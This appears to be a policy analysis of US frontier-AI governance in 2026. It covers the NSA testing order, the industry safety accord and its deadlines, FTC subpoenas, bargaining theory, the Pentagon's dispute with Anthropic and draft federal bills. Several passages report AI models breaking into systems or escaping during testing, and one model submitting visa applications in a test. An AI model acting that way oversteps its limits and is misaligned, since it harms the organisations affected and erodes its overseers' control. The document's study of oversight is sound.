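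That decision depends only on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", not on its size or the computing power used to train it. The agencies measure these capabilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. A model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon would not qualify if it lacked advanced cyber capabilities. The order deals directly with only one of the four dangers on Amodei's list.

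Choosing the NSA also moved frontier testing towards the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, has only a consulting role in this part of the order. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and it is harder for a developer to train a model to pass secret tests. But outside researchers can't check whether the tests are good, and developers can't work out in advance where the threshold lies. The agencies decide whether to share their assessments with developers, which the order allows "as appropriate".

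If the model qualifies, the official text lets the developer give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". A developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as running up to public release, which would normally come later.

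These partners are organisations that get the model before the public does, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had given similar early access to Mythos Preview in April, choosing the recipients itself. Under the order, the developer and the government choose them together, which gives officials some influence over which banks, utilities and software companies get early access. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release, so a developer could comply with the framework and still give the partners very little time to make repairs.

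The developer hands over its most valuable product during this process, and the order calls for "appropriate" protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, limits on how officials use the model, and "insider-risk", the danger that someone on the government's side steals or leaks it. The order leaves the agencies to settle the detailed terms with the companies. Under a closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company whose secrets leaked would need to sue under some other law. The order also doesn't require the agencies to publish their results, so the public might never learn that a model had done badly.

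The order also does not set out what happens after a bad test result. The developer does not have to fix the problem, and officials get no new power to block the release. Under the order, the testing section expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance". The developer could decide to wait, or officials could persuade it to release the model to fewer partners first. If the developer refused to do either, the government would need to use another law to block the release.

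The order leaves federal agencies' existing powers intact, and that summer the administration used export controls, which forced Anthropic to suspend two new models for several weeks. A developer that voluntarily shares a model may therefore give officials the evidence they need to restrict it under other laws, though refusing to share may make them suspicious. The law firm Ropes & Gray described the scheme as "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications", which seems fair, although the implications come from other statutes.

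*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing models before deployment, which overlooks the agreements CAISI reached the month before. The order added classified tests, a common time limit and a role for the NSA.

### The summer talks

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework with developers. Talks on voluntary standards took place in July, and a meeting with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI followed in early August.

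By then, the subject had changed to incidents involving models that companies were still testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their models shortly before the deadline, and by 6 August Meta had reported an incident too. The June framework schedules testing just before a model goes to outside partners, so even if it worked as intended, it could miss an escape that happened months earlier inside the developer's own systems. A developer may consult the government about a model "under development", but only to find out whether it will count as covered.

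Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful AI under the order, JURIST reported. The order does allow this, as the White House intended. The White House promoted the order as the work of a government going "hand-in-hand with American industry", in contrast to what it called Biden's top-down approach. BGR, whose clients have to deal with whatever rules emerge, thought a voluntary framework was "a workable starting point".

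The two sides were partly judging different things. The order gives officials a better way to learn about models' hacking ability before criminals do than separate deals with individual labs did, but it adds almost no protection against a developer that wants to release a dangerous model anyway.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House responded to the summer's escapes, and to the calls for a slowdown that followed, with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on Truth Social. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

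The accord's title is misleading because "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the accord uses the term to refer broadly to AI.

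The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four "layers" of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the layers.

The first layer is the controls themselves. A company should monitor its models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, checking what they can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. This goes well beyond the June order, which covers only hacking ability and applies near release. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". That phrase is clearly a response to the summer's escapes. Some qualification is sensible because security firms use models to attack their own systems on purpose, but the developer is the one who knows what it intended.

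Under the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems they find. Under the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. The fourth is a committee of independent board members, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

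Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. A listed American company has internal financial controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors, and most also have an internal audit team. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force following up the accord, used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. But financial auditors work under statutes and compare accounts with published standards, and they can lose their right to practise after a bad audit. The accord has a similar structure but no statutes or standards behind it, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

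The four layers determine who examines the controls, but they don't set a level of danger at which a company has to stop training a model or hold back its release. A company could find a serious risk, report it faithfully to its board committee and still release the model if the committee considered the problem solved. The reports also stay inside the company. The committee may have limited power over the person it is supposed to restrain. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

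### Who signed, and what "morally binding" means

Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI. Sam Altman was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

Nvidia probably gave up the least by signing, because the promises concern training and deploying models and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop models and rent out data centres where others run theirs. Microsoft had accepted federal testing in May. The accord therefore covers the five leading American labs but leaves out some companies that could build or host a frontier model in the United States, as well as all foreign developers.

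The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into laws or regulations, but they committed to the measures regardless. Basu called this a vague reference that keeps a tougher federal regime possible. The statement does not oblige any company to support a bill or Trump to sign one, and on the same day opponents in Congress blocked a bill on safety reviews.

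Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The comparison is poor because a constitution sets up institutions that can overrule its signatories. In practice, "morally binding" means that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties.

Newsweek mocked the phrase, arguing that AI cannot conceive of morality and that corporate boardrooms are hardly known for it (summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). The remark about AI misses the point, since executives made the promise, not their models. The remark about boardrooms is closer, but companies do keep some promises that no court would enforce, because breaking them in public is embarrassing and loses them customers, staff or the goodwill of officials. The weakness is that this only works if outsiders can see the breach. Under the accord, the people best placed to see one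 are the company's own staff, its directors and an auditor it pays. A company could neglect the controls for months without anybody outside having grounds to complain.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's side. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

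Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Michael is an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Kupor came into government from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped to fund Leading the Future. In 2025 Trump made Ferguson chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The group has plenty of experience in intelligence, defence and business, but none of the four is a specialist in AI safety.

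The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on 12 February 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress sits.

The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last heading adds loss of control, which the June order had left out. On television, Clayton called the meeting "very good" and said it built on the accord. Bloomberg reported that participants did not discuss new laws or rules, but it relied on the White House's own account.

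The task force already had to deal with a case in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. That week the four leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

The task force's demand that companies report to the government was new. Under the four layers of the accord, reports go to a company's board. Michael is building a system to give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a separate working group on the accord.

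Early reports would help because officials may otherwise learn of an incident only when the company chooses to tell them, as happened to some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. But the task force still has to decide which incidents companies should report. Users try to jailbreak popular models all the time, and most of the incidents that the labs were investigating in September had done no known harm outside the labs. Officials would struggle to find the few important cases if companies reported everything, but if companies reported only what they considered serious, they would again be deciding what the government knows.

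The choice of Michael, a Pentagon official, adds a difficulty for Anthropic in particular, because the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Michael is setting up the system through which Anthropic would report its failures. The company has a reason to report quickly, since officials have shown they are willing to punish it, but also a reason to disclose as little as it can.

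The leaders did not say what would happen to a company that reported late. The task force has no new rules to enforce, but its members could act on the warning through the powers of their own offices, such as those over military contracts. Companies would find it hard to predict the penalty in advance.

### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates. On 3 December Ashley Gold of Semafor, citing an unnamed administration official, reported that the companies had agreed to some dates. Later that evening the White House published the commitments on its Rapid Response 47 account on X. The terms therefore have an official source, though only a social media post.

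The dates came from a meeting between the six companies and the task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Clayton's three vice chairs attended, as did Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. The commitments remain voluntary.

| Deadline | What each company will do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is, and whether it can stop a project |
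| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who is qualified, what the auditor may see, and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls themselves have to work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping its commitments | Whether the meeting happens, and what follows if the committee finds a failure |

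The most important gap is in the second row. A company keeps its promise by signing a contract with an auditor before the new year. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the first audit might take two months or two years. How such an audit could work is a hard question, and four weeks is not long to choose a firm.

Another problem is that the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, although auditors normally compare what a company does with a standard. Each company may also write its own standards, so a lab with modest standards could get a better report than a lab with demanding ones. The regular meetings that the companies promised in September might produce a common standard, but there is no date for that.

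The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. If the committees do meet by then, it will probably be before any outside audit is complete, so at their first review the directors would rely mostly on what their company's own staff tell them. An outside auditor is meant to reduce that dependence.

Some steps are also easier for some companies than for others. A lab that already employs safety staff could meet the first deadline immediately by renaming an existing group. Nvidia, which mostly designs chips, has to decide what counts as a "technical safety control" in its business.

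The dates still improve on the accord, because a company can now fail to meet its commitments. Until 3 December a company could say that it was working on its four layers, and nobody could contradict it. On 1 January journalists and members of Congress can ask each of the six for the name of its auditor. A company does not have to answer, since only the roadmap requires an announcement, but a refusal would be informative. If the task force asks the companies, it will also know by its own deadline of 12 February whether they did what they had promised.

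### Supporters and critics

The administration regards cooperation with AI companies as better than regulation. At the signing, Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The best argument for this position is speed. If the companies meet their dates, they will have auditors three months after signing the accord and written standards a month later. Congress has spent years on AI bills without passing a law on frontier safety. Even if it passed one, the law would need regulations and would probably have to survive a few lawsuits before it changed anything. The companies can also revise voluntary standards quickly, which is useful when the models change every few months and nobody is yet sure which controls work.

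In June, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute worried that officials might turn the testing order against companies they disliked. His October article, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), discusses a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies that sets out a path towards self-regulation. He calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is not the accord's title, but his description matches the accord. He considers the framework in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation also appeals to a libertarian because it gives officials less discretion to abuse.

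Critics reply that speed matters little if the companies can stop complying whenever they like. The commitments are easiest to keep now, while the summer's incidents are fresh and the president is paying attention. They will be tested when a lab has a model ready, a rival is about to release a similar one, and the auditor asks for another month, because nothing in the accord or the December dates would require the lab to wait.

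Amodei's position is between the two. He signed the accord but did not consider it sufficient, whereas Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. Both could be content with the same text because of its line about future laws.

They disagree about whether the accord makes a law more likely. It could, because companies that have already paid for auditors and board committees would lose little if Congress required the same of everyone, and they might welcome a rule that also bound Microsoft, Amazon and any newcomer. It could also make a law less likely by giving members of Congress who would rather not vote on one a respectable reason to wait. The administration has so far acted as though it prefers to wait. Trump said at the signing that AI firms should police themselves, and according to the White House, the task force did not discuss legislation at its first meeting.

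## What each side can offer and threaten

The six companies signed the September accord voluntarily, and the White House could have held out for stricter terms. What each party accepts depends on what it expects to happen without a deal. A lab will agree to safety measures if it expects refusing to cause it more trouble than complying. Officials will accept a lab's offer if they could not get more another way, for example by going to Congress. The terms that both sides prefer to no deal make up the bargaining range. Sometimes the range is empty, and then even skilful negotiators won't reach a lasting deal.

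### Bargaining under the threat of a law

In the 1990s economists studied the same problem with polluters, who often signed voluntary agreements while legislators considered harsher measures. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) provides a standard model. As Segerson and Wu (2006) describe it, a regulator negotiates with one firm or an industry representative over how much pollution to cut, and a law may follow if the talks fail.

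In the simplest form of the model, p is the chance that the law passes. A firm that refuses the deal pays the full cost of the law with probability p, and otherwise pays nothing. It therefore accepts a voluntary measure when:

cost of the measure ≤ p × expected cost of the law

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a law would cost a lab $500 million and has a 30% chance of passing. Refusing voluntary measures would then cost the lab $150 million on average, so it would accept measures costing up to that much to avoid the law. If lobbying cuts the chance to 10%, the lab would accept measures costing only up to $50 million. The lobbying would save it up to $100 million in concessions, over three times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together would spend on federal lobbying in a year at their recent rate.

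Officials should also refuse any deal that gives them less than 30% of the law's full protection, because they have a 30% chance of getting all of it if they hold out. If the lab can provide that much for $100 million, the bargaining range runs from $100 million to $150 million. A deal is possible here only because the lab can protect the public more cheaply than the law would. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) gives flexibility as a possible reason for this, since a voluntary agreement can let the firm choose its own methods.

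When p falls, the minimum that officials will accept also falls, because they too expect less from Congress. So lobbying against a law doesn't necessarily prevent a voluntary deal, but it makes the deal weaker.

The rule assumes that a deal removes the threat of the law, but the White House cannot promise that Congress won't pass it. If the lab in the example thinks the law would still have a 20% chance of passing after a deal, signing lowers its risk by only ten percentage points. The lab would then pay at most $50 million for the deal, unless the money also counted towards complying with the law.

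### Where AI differs from the model

Each frontier AI developer would like the others to make the commitments that keep Congress from legislating. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models a similar problem, in which an industry can avoid an emissions tax if it meets a collective target. Each firm is tempted to stay out and let others cut emissions, but a sub-group still has reason to join. Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position to the firms that stay out, since they did not sign the accord but would benefit if it delayed a law. The comparison is limited because firms in a pollution agreement can make up for one that stays out by cutting more themselves, but extra care at five AI labs can't undo the harm if a sixth lab's model breaks into a bank's systems.

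A lab may also agree to more than the rule predicts because customers, staff or investors care about its reputation. Nobody knows how much harm frontier models will do, so officials can't easily tell how much of a law's protection a deal gives them. The chance of a law passing can also change suddenly. The labs were in a weaker position after the July break-ins, even if nobody had rewritten a bill.

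Under the rule, a law is a burden on the company, but Amodei has asked for one. If a law held back less careful rivals, Anthropic might gain from it overall, in which case threatening to pass it would win no concessions. Officials could do better by offering to pass it in return for them.

Later economists relaxed some of these assumptions. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) made both the threatened rule and its chance of passing depend on events inside the model. This is closer to how Washington works, where companies lobby over both. A further version, *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004), allowed for weak enforcement, which matters because a firm that expects to break its promises unpunished can promise almost anything.

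A deal can also suit both parties and be bad for everyone else. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, could not rule out agreements that raise compliance costs and leave society worse off. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered agreements in which the government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity. These agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out stronger ones.

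Lyon's account fits the September accord fairly well. The companies got a White House ceremony, and on the same day opponents in Congress blocked a bill on safety reviews. If a serious threat of legislation had produced the accord, its terms would probably have been stricter. But the companies had other reasons to keep officials happy, because the government can hurt them without passing a law.

### What the government holds

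The government is a large customer of AI companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close military ties with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Threatening to cancel contracts gives the government less leverage than it might seem. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford to lose. The threat becomes serious when officials can also scare away other customers.

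Licences to export chips matter most to Nvidia, which wants to sell in China. They have little direct value to OpenAI or Anthropic, which may even prefer that scarce chips stay in America. They are also awkward to offer in exchange for safety promises, because a promise from Nvidia doesn't make a dangerous chip sale to China any safer, and officials have no good reason to refuse a licence for a harmless one. Export controls on the models themselves put much more direct pressure on labs, as Anthropic found when it had to suspend two models that summer.

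All labs need data centres and the electricity to run them, so permits are valuable to them. In a March 2026 policy framework, the White House (2026) asked Congress to speed up federal permits for AI infrastructure, including on-site power plants, without demanding any safety measures in return. The administration wants the data centres built, so a threat to hold up permits would not be very believable. The framework also leaves zoning to the states, which limits what the federal government can promise.

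Congress has more to trade, including preemption of state laws, limits on liability and relief from antitrust law. A federal safety law is potentially the strongest threat because it would bind every lab, but the White House said throughout 2026 that it preferred cooperation, so it can't get much by threatening one.

### The FTC subpoenas

An agency can start an investigation without asking Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026. By the end of September it covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

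On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was a request of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to reporters (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

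On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its share offering to investors. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that individuals at other AI companies also received demands, but the agency would not name them. Anthropic had told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

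Such demands gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and are not findings of wrongdoing, but they are still a threat because they take up executives' time and worry investors. They are also a clumsy way to get safer models. The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, which has little to do with biological weapons or a model that escapes from a test. Both companies had publicly disclosed their break-ins before the subpoenas arrived, so a lab that finds a similar incident next year may decide to say less, when the Super Intelligence Force wants labs to say more.

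### What the companies hold

Officials need the labs' technical knowledge, and a good negotiator can use that need without making any threat. A lab can explain generously or answer only the questions it is asked. Its other strong source of leverage is access to a model that nobody else has.

Mythos Preview showed how valuable such access can be. In April 2026 the government was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's exclusion from federal work. Around the same time, according to news reports that Anthropic filed in the case, the National Security Agency and NASA began using the model, and the White House budget office prepared rules to let other agencies use it. Officials wanted the hacking model enough to work with a company that the Pentagon had called a security risk. This kind of leverage doesn't last, however. Anthropic's lead was about seven months, so it could expect a rival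 to offer something similar within a year.

Labs can also offer investment, which brings construction work and tax revenue, or threaten to build elsewhere. The threat is doubtful from an American lab whose customers and suppliers are mostly in the United States. The offer is losing its appeal because so many voters have rejected data centres.

In 2026 some companies considered offering the government shares. In June Trump said that Washington might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic stayed out (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5% stake (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Neither the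 September accord nor the December commitments give the government any shares.

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) notes that a stake raises questions about conflicts of interest. If a lab were worth $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $50 billion, and a safety rule that cut the lab's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion. The government already has some conflict of this kind because it takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, but that tax applies to every company. If only some labs gave shares, the government would gain when those labs beat the others.

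The remaining card is to refuse government work. Anthropic played it in February.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

This was the year's harshest use of government power against a lab, and it was meant to remove safeguards. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts.

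American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance. Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

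On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the Pentagon needs it.

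Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth's ban was far more dangerous to Anthropic than losing the contract. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers asked it what the measures meant.

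Talks continued anyway. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, wrote the four-page memorandum of 2 March that justified the designation. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military's software. The designation looks more like an attempt to raise the pressure during a negotiation, although Lin concluded that officials mainly wanted to punish Anthropic publicly for criticising them.

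Anthropic sued. The Pentagon had used two different laws, which sent the dispute to two courts with opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
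| First ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked the measures | April: the judges refused to block the exclusion |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In April the appeals judges weighed the military's wartime needs against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair process and had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. By then the Justice Department had retreated from Hegseth's announcement, telling the court that contractors could use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War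 Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The September ruling concerned the broader 2018 law. The majority held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic whatever its motives, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and so could make a future version refuse military tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out both opinions.

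The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable concern about reliability, but it does not explain why a company that supplies the military with boots should have to stop using Claude for its accounting. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the maker of mission-critical software reserves control over lawful military uses. An army does not want to discover a contract's limits during an operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do and which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with.

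The September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

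### How much refusing achieved

Anthropic kept its two restrictions but did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI without them. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time the talks with Anthropic collapsed. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was ready to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. Refusing alone gives a lab little leverage when three competitors want the contract. The labs would have much more if they all refused together, but competitors who agree on whom to supply may violate antitrust law.

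The appeals court's reasoning could also complicate safety deals. Officials who negotiate over safety want a developer to keep control of its models so that it can train out dangerous behaviour and restrict harmful uses. The majority treated the power to shape a model's behaviour as a source of risk when the developer disagrees with the Pentagon about how the model is used. A lab that keeps the control safety officials want could therefore alarm the officials who buy its software. The ruling only covers military supply chains, but all the leading labs want to sell to the military.

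### Customer, promoter and regulator

A threat works only if the other party believes that it will suffer if it refuses and be left alone if it agrees. After February, no lab can doubt that the administration will carry out a threat, even an expensive one. It is less clear that a lab that agrees will be left alone. Government lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. The appeals court disagreed and held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. If Lin is right, the next lab to receive an ultimatum has less reason to give in.

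A few people hold several of the government's roles. Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic, is building the Super Intelligence Force's system for reporting incidents. Andrew Ferguson, who helps to lead the task force, also chairs the FTC. Labs cannot easily tell whether a candid answer to the task force will end up in an investigation or a contract dispute, so a lawyer would probably advise them to be careful.

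The White House also weakens its own bargaining position by promoting the industry. Its March framework calls for American "AI dominance" and asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. If officials threaten to delay a model, the lab can reply with the White House's own argument that a delay would help China. The White House made a similar argument in May, when it dropped the longer review period.

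Mixed roles can sometimes help. As a customer, the government can require safety tests without waiting for Congress, and the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before approving it for use. Congress has also separated conflicting roles before. In 1974 it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave the regulation to a separate agency. Congress could do the same for AI, although the White House has asked it not to.

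Until then, the government can bargain most credibly for safety measures it wants anyway, such as early access to hacking models, help with repairing software and prompt warning of incidents. It asked for roughly these measures in 2026. A lab has less reason to believe officials who threaten to delay an American model or promise to respect limits on its military use, because doing either would mean giving up something the officials want.

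## What a binding federal law might contain, and who would vote for it

Companies can abandon the September accord at any time, and a future president could cancel the June testing order without Congress. An act of Congress would bind every developer until Congress changed it. By December 2026 companies and members of Congress had drafted several versions of such a law, and most would require the largest developers to undergo outside examination. The drafts differ mainly over who could stop a dangerous model, how much proof that would take, and whether states could keep their own rules.

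### The main proposals

Anthropic alone has produced three proposals. In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing, and the company published a matching framework. Anthropic then showed lawmakers a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson described the draft as the June proposals in bill form. At the end of November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

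The FRONTIER Act is the most developed bill in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as part of a wider package (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November principles | FRONTIER Act |
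|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models above a computing threshold, with heavier duties for bigger companies |
| Who tests | A public agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Outside testers, plus evaluators inside the labs | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department |
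| Who can stop a model | The government, if the risk is unacceptable | A federal court, if Commerce shows an imminent catastrophic risk | The government, which could block risky training | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| What must be reported | Safety incidents, promptly | Imminent risks, by the evaluator, within 72 hours | Risk assessments | Serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
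| State laws on the same matters | Stay, unless Congress is at least as strict | Mostly overridden | States may go further in most areas | Mostly overridden |

OpenAI has published a blueprint of its own. Its main requirements are evaluations for severe risks, transparency reports that outsiders can compare, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", which would make federal contracts depend on meeting the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements rest on test methods that do not exist yet, so the blueprint leaves out the first steps needed to carry them out. That objection applies to every proposal in the table. A procurement gate is a weaker sanction than a block, because a lab that failed would lose its federal customers but could still sell the model to everyone else.

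### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Everyone who trains such a model would have to publish a report on its risks when releasing it, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. "Large" developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they did. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier.

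The top tier would probably cover Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the thresholds.

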